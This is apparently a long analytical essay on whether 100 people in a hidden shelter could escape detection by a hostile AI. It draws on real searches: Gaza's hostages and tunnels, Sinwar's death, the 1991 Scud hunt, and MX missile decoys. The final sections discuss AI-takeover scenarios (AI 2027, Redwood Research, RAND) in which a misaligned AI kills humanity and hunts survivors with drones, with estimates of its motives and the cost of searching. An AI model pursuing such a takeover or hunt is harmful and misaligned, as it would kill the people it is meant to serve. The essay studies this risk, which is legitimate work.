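Gaza is the closest thing to a test of modern surveillance against people hiding underground. It covers about 365 square kilometres, roughly a quarter the size of London. After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel watched it almost constantly with drones, Israeli and American agencies intercepted communications, and Israeli troops searched much of it on foot.

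The attackers took 251 hostages, and Hamas already held two living Israelis and the bodies of two soldiers. The Associated Press's *A look at the hostages left in Gaza, by the numbers* (2025) gives the count two years later, just after the last living hostages came home.

| What happened to the 255 hostages by 15 October 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Came back alive through exchanges or other deals | 160 |
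| Israeli forces rescued them alive | 8 |
| Hamas and other groups returned their bodies in deals | 15 |
| Israeli forces recovered their bodies | 51 |
| Bodies still in Gaza | 21 |

Israel rescued only eight of the hostages who returned alive, or one in 21. That number doesn't show how many it could find, because a rescue also requires reaching the hostage before the guards shoot. In June 2024 Israeli forces freed four people from two blocks of flats in Nuseirat. The raid killed one Israeli officer and, by Gaza's count, at least 276 Palestinians. That September Hamas indicated that its guards would kill hostages if troops came near.

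The danger also affected where the army searched. According to Ynet's *Israel Gaza tunnel hunt slows as Hamas regains foothold in central Strip*, a brigade commander acknowledged that Israeli forces had avoided large ground operations in central Gaza partly because of signs that hostages might be there. So some hostages may have stayed hidden because the army didn't search for them, and others because it considered a rescue too dangerous. Only Israeli intelligence could say how many were in each group. The risk of killing survivors wouldn't deter an AI that was trying to kill them, though it might deter one that was trying to keep them alive.

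ABC News' *Negotiations so far more effective than rescues in bringing Israeli hostages home* lists the eight rescues, which suggest that flats were the weakest hiding places. Six of the eight hostages were in flats. Troops found Qaid Farhan Alkadi, the last to be rescued, in a tunnel in August 2024.

Searches for dead hostages are a cleaner test of detection than searches for living ones, because captors cannot threaten to kill the dead. By October 2025, after two years, Israeli forces had recovered 51 of 87 bodies, or 59 per cent. Some of the rest lay in areas the army did not control. But WRVO's *Israel's military says it found the final hostage body in Gaza* (2026) reports that the last, the policeman Ran Gvili, was in a cemetery on the Israeli-held side. The army found him in January 2026, acting on intelligence. A shelter full of living people would be easier to detect than a grave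 among other graves, which has almost no signature.

Searchers sometimes failed to identify hostages even when they met them. In December 2023 Israeli soldiers shot dead three hostages who had escaped from their captors and were approaching them with a white cloth. Five days earlier, a camera on an army dog had recorded the men's voices inside the building where they were, but the army recovered the recording only after their deaths.

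### Mapping the tunnels

Israel wanted to find and destroy the tunnels themselves, so its search for them gives a better idea of what a determined searcher can do. Two years before the war, Hamas said it had built more than 500 kilometres of tunnels, according to Reuters' *Inside the tunnels of Gaza*. The Israeli army at one point estimated about 400 kilometres, but later estimates were higher. JNS's *Beneath Gaza, Israel's war with Hamas has only just begun* cites one from 2024 of 560 to 720 kilometres, which would be one and a half to two kilometres of tunnel for every square kilometre of Gaza.

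After 18 months of war, Israeli officials estimated that they had destroyed only a quarter of Hamas's tunnel network, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel estimates 'only a quarter of Hamas tunnels destroyed' since war began*. In January 2026 the Palestinian newspaper Felesteen, citing the Israeli news site Walla, reported that the army had reached about half of it. Destroying a tunnel takes much longer than finding one, so these figures probably understate how much the army had located. JNS describes one tunnel that took 12,000 cubic metres of concrete, about 1,000 lorry loads.

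Beit Hanoun, a town in the north-east corner of Gaza, gives a better measure because the Israeli army searched it again after the October 2025 ceasefire. The army had dismantled about three kilometres of tunnel there earlier in the war. It then found another 11 kilometres through months of systematic drilling, according to Ynet's *IDF demolishes Hamas' 'northern fortress' in Beit Hanoun*. If the army knew about few of these additional tunnels before the drilling, the fighting had uncovered little more than a fifth of the total length, in one of the places where Israeli troops had fought hardest.

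To find tunnels, engineers drill holes dozens of metres deep at fixed intervals, then lower sensors that detect metal and empty spaces. They first drilled about 14 metres apart, then reduced the spacing to seven or less because they kept finding tunnels. Halving the spacing doubles the number of holes along a line and quadruples it over an area. The army said it was highly confident that it had an accurate picture of the network, but Ynet reported that new tunnels kept turning up, including one wide enough for three lorries side by side.

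Such a drill would hit a shelter more easily than a tunnel. Two holes that miss a tunnel a metre wide would not both miss a set of rooms 30 metres across, if they went deep enough. But Israel already knew which strip of land to drill, and someone looking for a shelter would first have to find the right hill.

Years of watching from above did not show where Gaza's tunnels were. Yehuda Kfir, an Israeli civil engineer and former army construction officer, told The Media Line (*Why Are 60% of Gaza's Tunnels Intact, and Can Israel Destroy Them?*) that Western armies have concentrated almost entirely on the air and the surface. The city also gave the diggers cover. An Israeli officer told JNS that nobody notices if 200 lorries of sand leave a building site instead of ten. The shelter's builders would need 1,500 lorry loads, which could go unnoticed in a city but would be harder to hide on an empty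 hillside.

The bombing then created new cover. Another officer asked how anyone watching a ruined neighbourhood could tell someone digging for belongings from someone digging a tunnel. A more capable machine might tell them apart by following the same people for weeks, but it would need a continuous view.

Some discoveries depended on luck. Felesteen, citing the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, reported that heavy rain caused a large collapse about 800 metres inside the border fence, in an area under Israeli control. The army suspected that the collapse had exposed an important tunnel it had not known about.

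Not all of Gaza's tunnels were secret. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, reports estimates of more than 5,000 shafts, and thousands of people must have dug or used them. Hamas could withstand losing many tunnels as long as the searcher did not find all of them at once, but the 100 people have only one shelter.

### Yahya Sinwar's last year

Sinwar led Hamas in Gaza and planned the October attack, so he was probably the most wanted man in the world for the following year. Israel's domestic intelligence service, Shin Bet, set up a special unit to find him. The United States tried to intercept his messages and supplied ground-penetrating radar, according to Deccan Herald's *Israel's hunt for the elusive leader of Hamas*.

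At first Israeli intelligence could monitor Sinwar's communications. Ynet's *US, Israel join forces on hunt for Hamas' Sinwar* reports that the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, argued for letting fuel into Gaza so that the tunnels would still have power and Israel could keep listening. Then Sinwar stopped using mobile and satellite phones and relied on couriers, as bin Laden had.

The searchers still came close. On 31 January 2024 commandos raided a tunnel complex that Sinwar had left only days before. The Jerusalem Post reports that they found documents and about $1 million in shekels. *Tunnel networks, intelligence failures, and military precision* (Ilnai, 2025) describes how Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, escaped from a tunnel in Khan Younis disguised as women, leaving behind coffee that was still hot. Sinwar survived because he could move. People in a fixed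 shelter would be in just as much danger if searchers learned their location a few days late.

On 16 October 2024, an Israeli patrol in the Tal al-Sultan district of Rafah saw three militants and opened fire. One fled alone into a building, and a tank fired at it. A small drone went in and filmed him wounded. Soldiers found his body the next day and only then realised he was Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas. BBC's *How Israel found and killed Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar* calls it a chance encounter and notes that he had few guards and no hostages with him.

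The encounter was only partly chance. The New York Times' *Alone yet defiant at the end* (2024) says that troops had spent weeks combing the district because intelligence suggested senior Hamas officials were hiding there. Ynet's *Sinwar's desperate last moments* says the encounter grew out of the effort to find and destroy tunnels in Rafah, and Ilnai adds that a shoe print helped lead the army to Sinwar. In Koopman's formula, the intelligence made the area (A) small and the weeks of patrols made the path (L) long, which made an unplanned encounter fairly likely.

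Intelligence led Israel to other commanders who were hiding among civilians or underground. JNS's *IDF: 60 km of Khan Yunis tunnels dismantled* (2026) reports that Israel killed Deif in Al-Mawasi, an area it had designated for displaced civilians, and Sinwar's brother Mohammed in a command centre beneath a hospital.

### What the software found

Israel also used software to choose targets in Gaza. Intelligence officers told Israeli journalists in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 men as suspected militants, about one in ten of them wrongly. The officers said another program sent an alert when a marked man went home. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

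If the officers were right, the software was good at producing long lists of men who had phones, addresses and regular habits. Sinwar, the man Israel most wanted, had given up all three, which may be why a system that could flag tens of thousands of people did not find him in a year of searching.

People who give up their phones to hide can still be found through their bodyguards' phones. On 16 June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran, Iran's president and other senior officials met in a bunker about 30 metres under a hillside in Tehran. They came separately and without phones, but Israeli aircraft bombed the entrances. The officials survived, but some of the guards outside were killed. Journalists later reported that Israel had been tracking the guards' phones. Israeli officials have said that they used AI to sift intelligence for the campaign, but they have not said how much it helped them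 find this meeting.

Police have used machine-read cameras in a similar way. In December 2025 they spent five days looking for a gunman who had killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island. Automatic licence-plate readers had recorded his rental car since before the shooting, but the records were of little use until a witness described a suspicious car to police. The rental company then supplied the driver's name, and police found him dead in a storage unit in New Hampshire. An AI could look for every unusual car at once without waiting for a witness, but it would then have to rule out a great many ordinary drivers.

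In both cases, the software tracked people who still drove, carried phones or were around others who did. Neither case shows how well it would find people who had stayed indoors for years.

### The people missing from the record

Izzat Ibrahim al-Douri, Saddam's deputy, came from Ad-Dawr, the town where American soldiers found Saddam. The Americans also hunted al-Douri and offered a $10 million reward for him, but they never caught him. He died in October 2020, more than 17 years after the fall of Baghdad.

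Any estimate of the risk of discovery depends heavily on whether it includes al-Douri. Saddam, bin Laden and Sinwar spent about 11 years in hiding between them before all three were found, which gives a yearly discovery risk of 27 per cent. At that rate, a shelter would have less than one chance in 10,000 of lasting thirty years. Adding al-Douri's 17 years lowers the yearly risk to about 10 per cent and raises the chance of lasting thirty years to 4 per cent, though four men are far too few for a reliable estimate.

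The hermits and soldiers have the opposite problem. The four cases in the table total about 125 years in hiding, or a risk of roughly 3 per cent a year, but they are famous because they lasted so long. If the warden had caught Knight after eight months, the case would have received only a short report in a local newspaper.

People who were never found are missing from every list. Yokoi's last two companions on Guam died around 1964 in a hiding place that no search had reached. If he had died with them, the records would presumably still count all three among the dead of 1944.

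## Why were mobile missile launchers hard to find?

Al-Douri could stay hidden by doing very little, but the crew of a mobile missile launcher has to come out of hiding to fire. The launcher is a heavy lorry that carries a missile to a firing point, raises it upright, launches it and drives away. In 1991 the United States and its allies spent six weeks hunting for about thirty of these lorries in Iraq. They controlled the air throughout, but they could not prove that their aircraft had destroyed any of the lorries.

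### Six weeks over the desert

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) traces the failure to stop them partly to planners' assumptions. The planners expected Iraq to fire at first from fixed or known sites. They thought mobile crews would need several hours to prepare each launch, as Soviet crews did, and would give off recognisable signals in the meantime. They also did not expect decoys to cause much trouble.

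Iraq did not use its fixed launchers. Most of the mobile ones had probably left their bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the war began. American analysts noticed vehicles disappearing, but they mostly reported each change separately, and the planners did not realise that the whole force was dispersing. An AI analysis of all the reports together might have revealed the dispersal, but it would not have shown where the launchers had gone.

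Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* says allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. The survey counts only about 1,460 strikes, mainly because many patrols found no Scuds and bombed something else. Nearly half of the strikes hit fixed launch sites or places where a launcher might hide, such as culverts and road bridges. Only about 215 were attacks on what crews took to be mobile launchers.

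During the war, according to Time, American commanders announced that they had knocked out 16 mobile launchers. Aircrews eventually reported destroying about 80, and special forces claimed another nine to eleven. But American intelligence estimated that Iraq had started with about 35, less than half the number the aircrews claimed. After the war, Iraq declared 19 to the United Nations. Inspectors destroyed ten of them and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the other nine. According to the survey, aircraft or special forces may have destroyed a handful during the fighting, but there was no indisputable proof that aircraft alone had destroyed any.

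Most of the pilots had hit something, but some of their targets were decoys. Even on the ground, UN observers could not tell the best decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards. Other targets were tanker lorries, which looked much like launchers on radar and infrared sensors. On 30 January, American officers showed journalists a video of an attack on what they said were at least three launchers. The vehicles were far more likely to have been commercial fuel trucks.

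The mistake lasted because Iraq seemed to be running out of launchers. It fired an average of 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day after that. The hunt probably slowed the crews down by making them spend more time hiding, but launches partly recovered towards the end of the war. An AI that bombed suspected shelters from the air could make the same mistake, because it would be hard to tell from a crater whether anyone had been living underneath.

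### Gone within minutes

Iraqi crews fired more than 80 per cent of their missiles at night. They had greatly cut their preparation time, apparently took orders by landline or courier instead of radio, and could leave a launch site within minutes of firing.

A launch is very bright, and aircrews saw 42 of them. They could pick out a target well enough to attack it in only eight cases, according to the survey's summary volume, which Frontline's *Weapons* reproduces. Even if all eight attacks had destroyed a launcher, which they almost certainly did not, the risk of losing a launcher would have been about 9 per cent per launch.

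The aircraft's sensors were a large part of the problem. In late 1990, the Air Force had pilots look for a real Scud launcher at night in a test called Touted Gleam. Even when they had its precise coordinates, the launcher was "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat. A Pentagon advisory board, however, thought an experienced crew had a fairly good chance of finding it if they knew its position to within a kilometre or two. Pilots also typically stayed above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas instead of over them, which the Israelis thought too cautious.

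A cheap drone with a modern thermal camera can fly much lower than the piloted aircraft of 1991, without risking a pilot. The poor sensors of 1991 are therefore a bad guide to what an AI could do. The launcher crews also had the advantage of leaving before anyone could act on a sighting, which depends less on camera quality.

### Radar over North Korean roads

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued that hiding had become much harder since the Scud hunt. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Their example was an American-led operation against a small force of North Korean nuclear missiles on mobile launchers. The launchers would sit in fortified garages in peacetime, and some would disperse in a war.

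One study made a digital map of North Korea's roads and calculated how much of the road network different sensors could see past the mountains. The satellites in its model use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), and newer processing lets them pick out moving vehicles. A civilian satellite of this kind could already scan a strip about 150 kilometres wide.

| Sensors | Share of roads in view | Main assumptions |
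|---|---|---|
| One radar satellite on a usable pass | 90% on average | It passes within 1,500 km of the Korean peninsula |
| Four drones outside the border | 54% | They stay 80 km away, at 60,000 feet |
| Four stealthy drones inside the country | 84% | Another sensor cues them, they fly for up to 5 minutes, and they see for 50 km |
| Both groups of drones | 97% | As above |

Each satellite makes about 2.5 usable passes a day. If the United States and its close allies pooled their military radar satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes. A launcher could still dash between hiding places in that time, but its crew would need to know the satellites' orbits and would have little room for error.

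The percentages measure lines of sight, which are only the first step towards finding a launcher. The radar satellites can tell that a moving vehicle is about the size of a truck, but something else has to identify what kind of truck it is. If each of the four stealthy drones inspects one vehicle every five minutes, they can check 48 an hour. Checking 1,000 trucks (an invented number) would take about 21 hours, and the trucks would keep moving. An AI with thousands of drones over the country would not have this bottleneck.

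Radar satellites are also limited by the mode they operate in. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), a sample application from a researcher who wanted to study the question, describes three modes of space radar, including one that detects only moving targets and one that covers only a small area. The first would miss a launcher parked in the open, and the second would show it only if someone had already chosen to look there. The application is a minor source, but the technical point is sound. The first mode would also be useless for finding a shelter, because shelters don't move.

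### What the Americans could already track

Some political scientists think hiding nuclear forces was never as safe as it seemed. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States developed substantial intelligence capabilities for tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, quotes their main claim that this intelligence was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed."

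The submarines are the clearest case. According to Lieber and Press, American forces at times followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, from port to sea and back. They listened for submarines with microphones on the seabed, and sent aircraft and other submarines to locate them more precisely. The Soviet navy learned in the late 1960s that the Americans were tracking its submarines, but then took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures.

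It is hard to say how complete the American success was, because much of the record is still secret and following a submarine in peacetime is easier than finding all of them on the first day of a war. The case matters for the shelter because the Soviet crews had believed they were hidden. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because an enemy that finds a new way to locate the hidden thing can make it completely vulnerable almost overnight, possibly without its owners knowing. The Soviet navy found out in time to change its submarines, but the 100 people under the hill would probably not learn of a new sensor until a machine arrived at the door.

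### More launchers and better tricks

The simplest way to counter better surveillance is to field more launchers. *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026), published by the website 38 North, reports that North Korea has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and that it is preparing to build more. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) reports that Kim Jong Un has unveiled more than 330 new short-range launchers at three ceremonies since 2022.

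Suppose the searchers have a 97 per cent chance of finding each launcher, independently of the others. With ten launchers, they have a 74 per cent chance of finding them all. With 200, the chance is 0.2 per cent, and on average six escape. Six may be far too many for an attacker who fears nuclear retaliation. Building many independent shelters would likewise make it more likely that some escape detection, though the people in any one shelter would still face a 97 per cent risk of being found.

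Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that machine learning could help a government locate launchers by sifting through data. But a disarming strike requires tracking each launcher until a weapon arrives, and they caution that this need for real-time tracking limits what better analysis can achieve. Recognising a launcher in a photograph a week after it was taken is almost useless, because the launcher can move in that time. A shelter stays in place, so the same delay would only postpone its discovery.

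They also warn that people can deceive the software. Altering an image in the right way can make a neural network misidentify it with high confidence, a problem that had no known solution at the time, and tampering with the training data can teach the network the wrong thing. Both methods are more promising for a government than for people in a shelter. Shelter builders would have to guess, before the takeover, which detector an AI might use years later, and they could not test their guess. A pattern that fooled a camera would also not hide the heat from a vent.

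Edward Geist, a policy researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI could thicken the fog of war, because the hider can also use it to produce false signals and plan convincing decoys. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, replies that machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noise, and that hiding will get harder as the software learns from more data. He adds that even sceptics accept that the people who operate nuclear forces will be less confident that they can hide them.

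Even if Geist's argument is right about rival governments, it offers little reassurance about hiding after a takeover. It depends on both sides having capable AI, and the people in the shelter would probably have nothing comparable to the system looking for them.

The dispute over launchers is unresolved. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in finding them. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* describes newer networks in which radar satellites watch wide areas and optical satellites return quickly to identify what the radar detected. Glaser's *The End of MAD?* (2025) introduces articles on whether small satellites, machine learning and other new technologies will let major powers undermine each other's ability to retaliate.

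A more recent hunt suggests that searchers have improved. During its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, Israel said it had disabled about half of Iran's missile launchers. If that is even roughly right, it is a far better result than in 1991. But Israel had aircraft and drones over much of the country and agents on the ground. The figure also comes from the attacker, as did the 80 launchers that pilots claimed in Iraq.

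### 200 missiles and 4,600 bunkers

In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to protect a new American missile, the MX, by hiding its location from the Soviet Union. The Air Force would build 4,600 concrete bunkers, officially called "shelters", in the deserts of Nevada and Utah for 200 missiles, or 23 bunkers for each missile. Huge transporters would drive from bunker to bunker and either leave the missile or simulate leaving it, so that an observer could not tell which one held the missile.

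The Soviet Union would know where all 4,600 bunkers were. If it could not tell which 200 held missiles, it would have to attack every bunker to be sure of destroying them all. An attack with 2,300 warheads, each certain to destroy one bunker, would leave an average of 100 missiles intact. If the Soviet Union learned where the missiles were, 200 warheads would be enough. The plan therefore depended on the Air Force keeping the missiles' locations secret while moving them in view of Soviet satellites.

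The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, examined the plan in its 1981 report *MX Missile Basing*. Each bunker or transporter without a missile would need a dummy that matched the real one in every signature a Soviet sensor might detect. Matching its weight would not be enough if the missile was warmer or affected a magnetic sensor differently. Engineers could alter either the dummy or the missile to make them match, but they would have had to maintain the match for decades, against sensors that nobody had yet invented.

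President Reagan cancelled the plan in October 1981 after strong opposition in Nevada and Utah, so nobody found out whether the dummies would have worked.

Cheap decoys can still work in a war. In 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had used wooden copies of American rocket launchers to draw at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the copies from the air, and Russia fired before anyone took a closer look. It had reason to hurry because a real launcher might have driven away.

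### One real shelter among decoys

Suppose the builders of the shelter copy the MX plan and surround one real site with N decoys. The searcher cannot tell them apart from a distance, but a visit always settles the question. If it visits them in random order, the average number of visits it needs to find the shelter is

(N + 2)/2

With 99 decoys, that is about 50 visits. An attacker with a single bomb and no way to inspect the sites would have only a 1 per cent chance of hitting the right one, so the decoys are excellent protection against such an attacker. The table shows how long they would delay searchers that can inspect the sites, based on the hundred human teams and the thousand drones from the earlier false-alarm example.

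| Sites, including the real one | Chance that one bomb hits the shelter | Average search by 100 teams, one visit each a day | Average search by 1,000 drones, ten visits each a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 50 days | Half a day |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 14 years | 50 days |
| 10 million | 0.00001% | 137 years | 500 days |

Each extra decoy adds an average of half a visit to the search. It is worth building only if it takes a smaller share of the builders' resources than half a visit takes of the searcher's. In the MX plan, each visit would have required a nuclear warhead on a long-range missile, which is so expensive that an extra concrete bunker could be worth building. A visit by a drone that the searcher already owns costs very little. To delay the thousand drones by an average of one year, the builders would need about 7.3 million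 decoys. Even at $1,000 each, they would cost $7.3 billion, hundreds of times as much as the shelter.

Ordinary places also cause far more false alarms than the builders could create with decoys. The earlier search of satellite images flagged about 149,000 such places, including quarries and old mines. A thousand decoys would lengthen that list by less than 1 per cent.

Decoys would last longer if a searcher could visit one and still not know whether it was the shelter. A drone that finds a locked steel door in a hillside may be unable to detect whether people are behind it without drilling or leaving a sensor. But the decoys would then have to match the shelter in more ways. Suppose the searcher has six independent tests, for signs such as heat, vibration and the volume of dug-out rock, and each decoy has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test. Of 99 decoys, one or two would pass all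 six on average. If the chance were 90 per cent, about 53 would.

Reaching 90 per cent would be expensive. To match the shelter's 20 kilowatts of heat for ten years, a decoy would need about 175,000 litres of diesel and a burner that kept working with nobody there to repair it. To match the shelter's spoil heap and its effect on local gravity, the builders would have to dig out 10,000 cubic metres of rock. The decoy would then cost nearly as much as the shelter, and the builders would do better to stock it with food and house another 100 people in it.

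Making the shelter resemble something that already exists in large numbers is cheaper than building decoys that resemble the shelter. An adapted mine does this to some extent, because thousands of abandoned mines act as decoys that nobody had to build or record. They also avoid the greatest danger of a deliberate decoy. If a drone finds an empty bunker with a heater running inside, the searcher learns that somebody nearby had something to hide, and the decoy's invoices may lead to whoever built the shelter.

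### Moving and staying put

A sighting of a launcher soon goes out of date. If the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, then 24 minutes after a satellite pass it could be up to 16 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres. After an hour, the circle covers about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and mountains make the real area smaller, but the searcher still has to act quickly or start the search again.

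Unlike a mobile launcher, a shelter stays in one place, so a searcher that sees a faint warm patch can wait a month for a clear night, compare the patch with a land register and send a drone when one is free. It can also combine many sightings that are too weak to be useful individually, which is hard to do with a moving target. Locating the shelter correctly once is enough, even from a ten-year-old photograph. Lieber and Press make the same point about missile silos, whose locations stay known once discovered.

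Staying put gives the 100 people in the shelter one large advantage over launcher crews, because they can keep the door shut and the radio off until their food runs out. Iraqi crews exposed themselves every time they fired, and aircrews saw almost half of the launches. Mobile launchers also need orders, fuel and spare parts. The Strategy Bridge's *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War*, an opinion piece, notes that they need much more communication than fixed missiles, and a searcher might intercept any message.

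The launchers were more like a shelter while they were hiding. The coalition bombed many bridges and culverts where they might have been, but it had little success in catching them as they left their hiding places or prepared to fire. That is encouraging for a shelter, but the hunt was short. Thirty launchers hiding for 43 days add up to about three and a half years. Even if none had been lost, the yearly discovery risk for each launcher could have been as high as 57 per cent, since that risk would still have left a 5 per cent chance of losing none. Six weeks of failure by the strongest air force in the world is therefore very weak evidence that a shelter could stay hidden for ten years.

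## Would an AI in control look for survivors?

The pilots over Iraq in 1991 had orders to find the launchers, but an AI in control of the world might have no reason to look for 100 people under a hill. Nobody has observed a takeover, so everything written about such an AI's goals is scenario or argument. The evidence covers only which machines would keep working if the people who run them died.

### What survivors would be to it

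In *AI 2027*, the scenario in which drones kill the last people in bunkers and submarines, the AI kills humanity because people have become an "impediment" to its factories. It also inherited the values of the two AIs that designed it, one of which aimed to eliminate potential threats. Neither reason applies very well to the people in the bunkers, who are not in the way of construction and could hardly threaten an economy of robots. The robots also scan their victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. Collecting brains would be a better reason to look for survivors, since each brain is more valuable to a collector as people become rarer, but *AI 2027* does not give this as the reason the drones hunt them.

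The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a more general argument from threat. People who built one superintelligence could build a rival, and killing them would be easier than monitoring the whole world for attempts. This is persuasive about people in cities. But the AI cannot kill hidden people until it finds them, and a shelter running on 10 kilowatts is much harder to find than a rival AI project, which needs advanced chips and a large power supply. An AI that feared only rivals could watch for those and ignore everyone else. (A shelter with a room full of AI chips would be another matter.)

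Resources are an even weaker reason to search. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same ground, though its author was quoting the figure from memory. That might be a reason to burn a forest, but the bodies of 100 adults contain only about 15 megawatt-hours, which a thousand small drones would use up in about five days of flying. An AI might well want the hill above a shelter for its stone or sunlight, but then it would clear the hill whether or not anyone was underneath.

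*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, another forum post, predicts that an AI would spare anyone who isn't trying to build a competitor, because "a god will not bother with killing ants." A reader objected that people kill a lot of ants. But people mostly kill the ants in their kitchens and ignore the ones in the woods, so being far from anything the AI cares about may protect people better than being harmless. The post recommends a boat, on the grounds that the ocean would be a low priority. But in AI 2027, the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

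An AI might also care slightly about people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humanity alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very faint preference for living humans could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. The post's guess is that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people die on average, with a 25 per cent chance that everyone does. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 of those 25 percentage points, the takeover itself for about 5, and an active wish to kill people for about 4.

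These are guesses, from a post described in its own text as "pretty low-effort notes". The post puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent, while one commenter put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. But if the breakdown is even roughly right, a hidden group is in more danger from an AI that never looks for it than from one that does.

Redwood Research also notes that an AI that cared slightly about people might boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter of its own. It could save only the people it knew about. If the 100 people had hidden perfectly, they would die, and they would have been better off if the AI had found them.

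### A first attack and the people it misses

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarised it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

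They found no plausible way to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and scattered for the world's roughly 12,000 warheads to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible.

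This shows that a single attack would probably leave survivors, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen to them afterwards, because an AI that had already won would have no deadline. It could take control without killing many people, then deal with the rest over a century. If the 800,000 survivors lived in groups of 100, there would be 8,000 groups, and the thousand drones from the earlier examples could visit them all in a day if the AI knew where they were. It would know most of the locations, since islands and Arctic villages are on maps. The hidden shelter would be among the last places it found, but that would save the people inside only if the AI stopped searching before it reached them.

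RAND's argument is stronger against an AI that still depends on people. Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction, including the ability to keep going without human help. They wrote that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

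### Who would run the power stations?

AI Impacts, a research group, also argues that an AI dependent on today's electricity grid would not survive killing all humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if it has the factories, mines and robots to maintain itself, repair its power plants and keep growing after every human has died.

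An AI without such robots would quickly lose the tools it needs to search. Power stations need fuel, and somebody has to reset them after a fault. A data centre's backup generators typically have enough diesel for a few days. Solar panels can work for decades, so an AI might keep running on a few racks of chips beside a solar farm, but it would also need working antennas and cables to receive satellite images.

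The satellites would last longer. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) calculated how soon a catastrophic collision could happen if satellites stopped dodging one another. They got 5.5 days as of June 2025, compared with 164 days in 2018. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026), which uses a modified version of this measure, explains that it is the wait for a collision anywhere in orbit, not the lifetime of one satellite. A collision every 5.5 days would destroy about 130 satellites in a year, roughly 1 per cent of those working in 2025, though debris would make later collisions more frequent.

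If nobody operated them, imaging satellites would probably stop taking pictures before collisions destroyed them. Many commercial ones fly about 500 kilometres up, where the thin air drags them down within several years if nobody fires their thrusters. Landsat and Sentinel-2 fly at 700 to 800 kilometres and could stay up for decades, but a satellite that receives no instructions from the ground for long enough usually switches to a safe mode and stops taking pictures.

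The chance of staying hidden in a shelter therefore depends heavily on when the AI takes over. If it killed everyone before robots could run its power stations, it would lose almost all of its surveillance within weeks and might not recover. An AI that waited for those robots would already be able to use them to search on the ground by the time anyone needed to hide. The AI in AI 2027 waits longer than people expect because delay improves its chances.

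This also makes the desk searcher less alarming. An AI that has taken control but has no robot workforce must keep many people alive to run its grid and ground stations. Their lorries, radios and heating would make the shelter's own activity harder to pick out. But the AI could order some of those people to go and look for the shelter.

### The price of looking

Suppose an AI sweeps all the world's land with thermal drones, each covering a strip 50 metres wide and flying 300 kilometres a day, the figures invented earlier. The drones would have to fly about 9 billion kilometres to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a shelter with a visible vent. A small drone uses roughly 10 watt-hours per kilometre, so the sweep would take 90 gigawatt-hours, which the world now generates in less than two minutes. A million drones could finish it in a month.

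The table compares the resources a search would take with the resources each searcher has. The robot numbers are based on AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month and its estimate that the robot economy could double by itself in about a year.

| Searcher | What it has | What a search takes |
|---|---|---|
| Desk | Existing satellites, archives and human workers | About 15 weeks on one processor to read the pictures, then four years for 100 human teams to check the flagged places |
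| Field | 12 million robots after a year of production | One million drones for a month, or 0.7 per cent of the robots' yearly work |
| Earth-moving | Nearly 800 million robots after six more doublings | The same sweep, now 0.01 per cent of their yearly work, or no search at all if its digging exposes the shelter |

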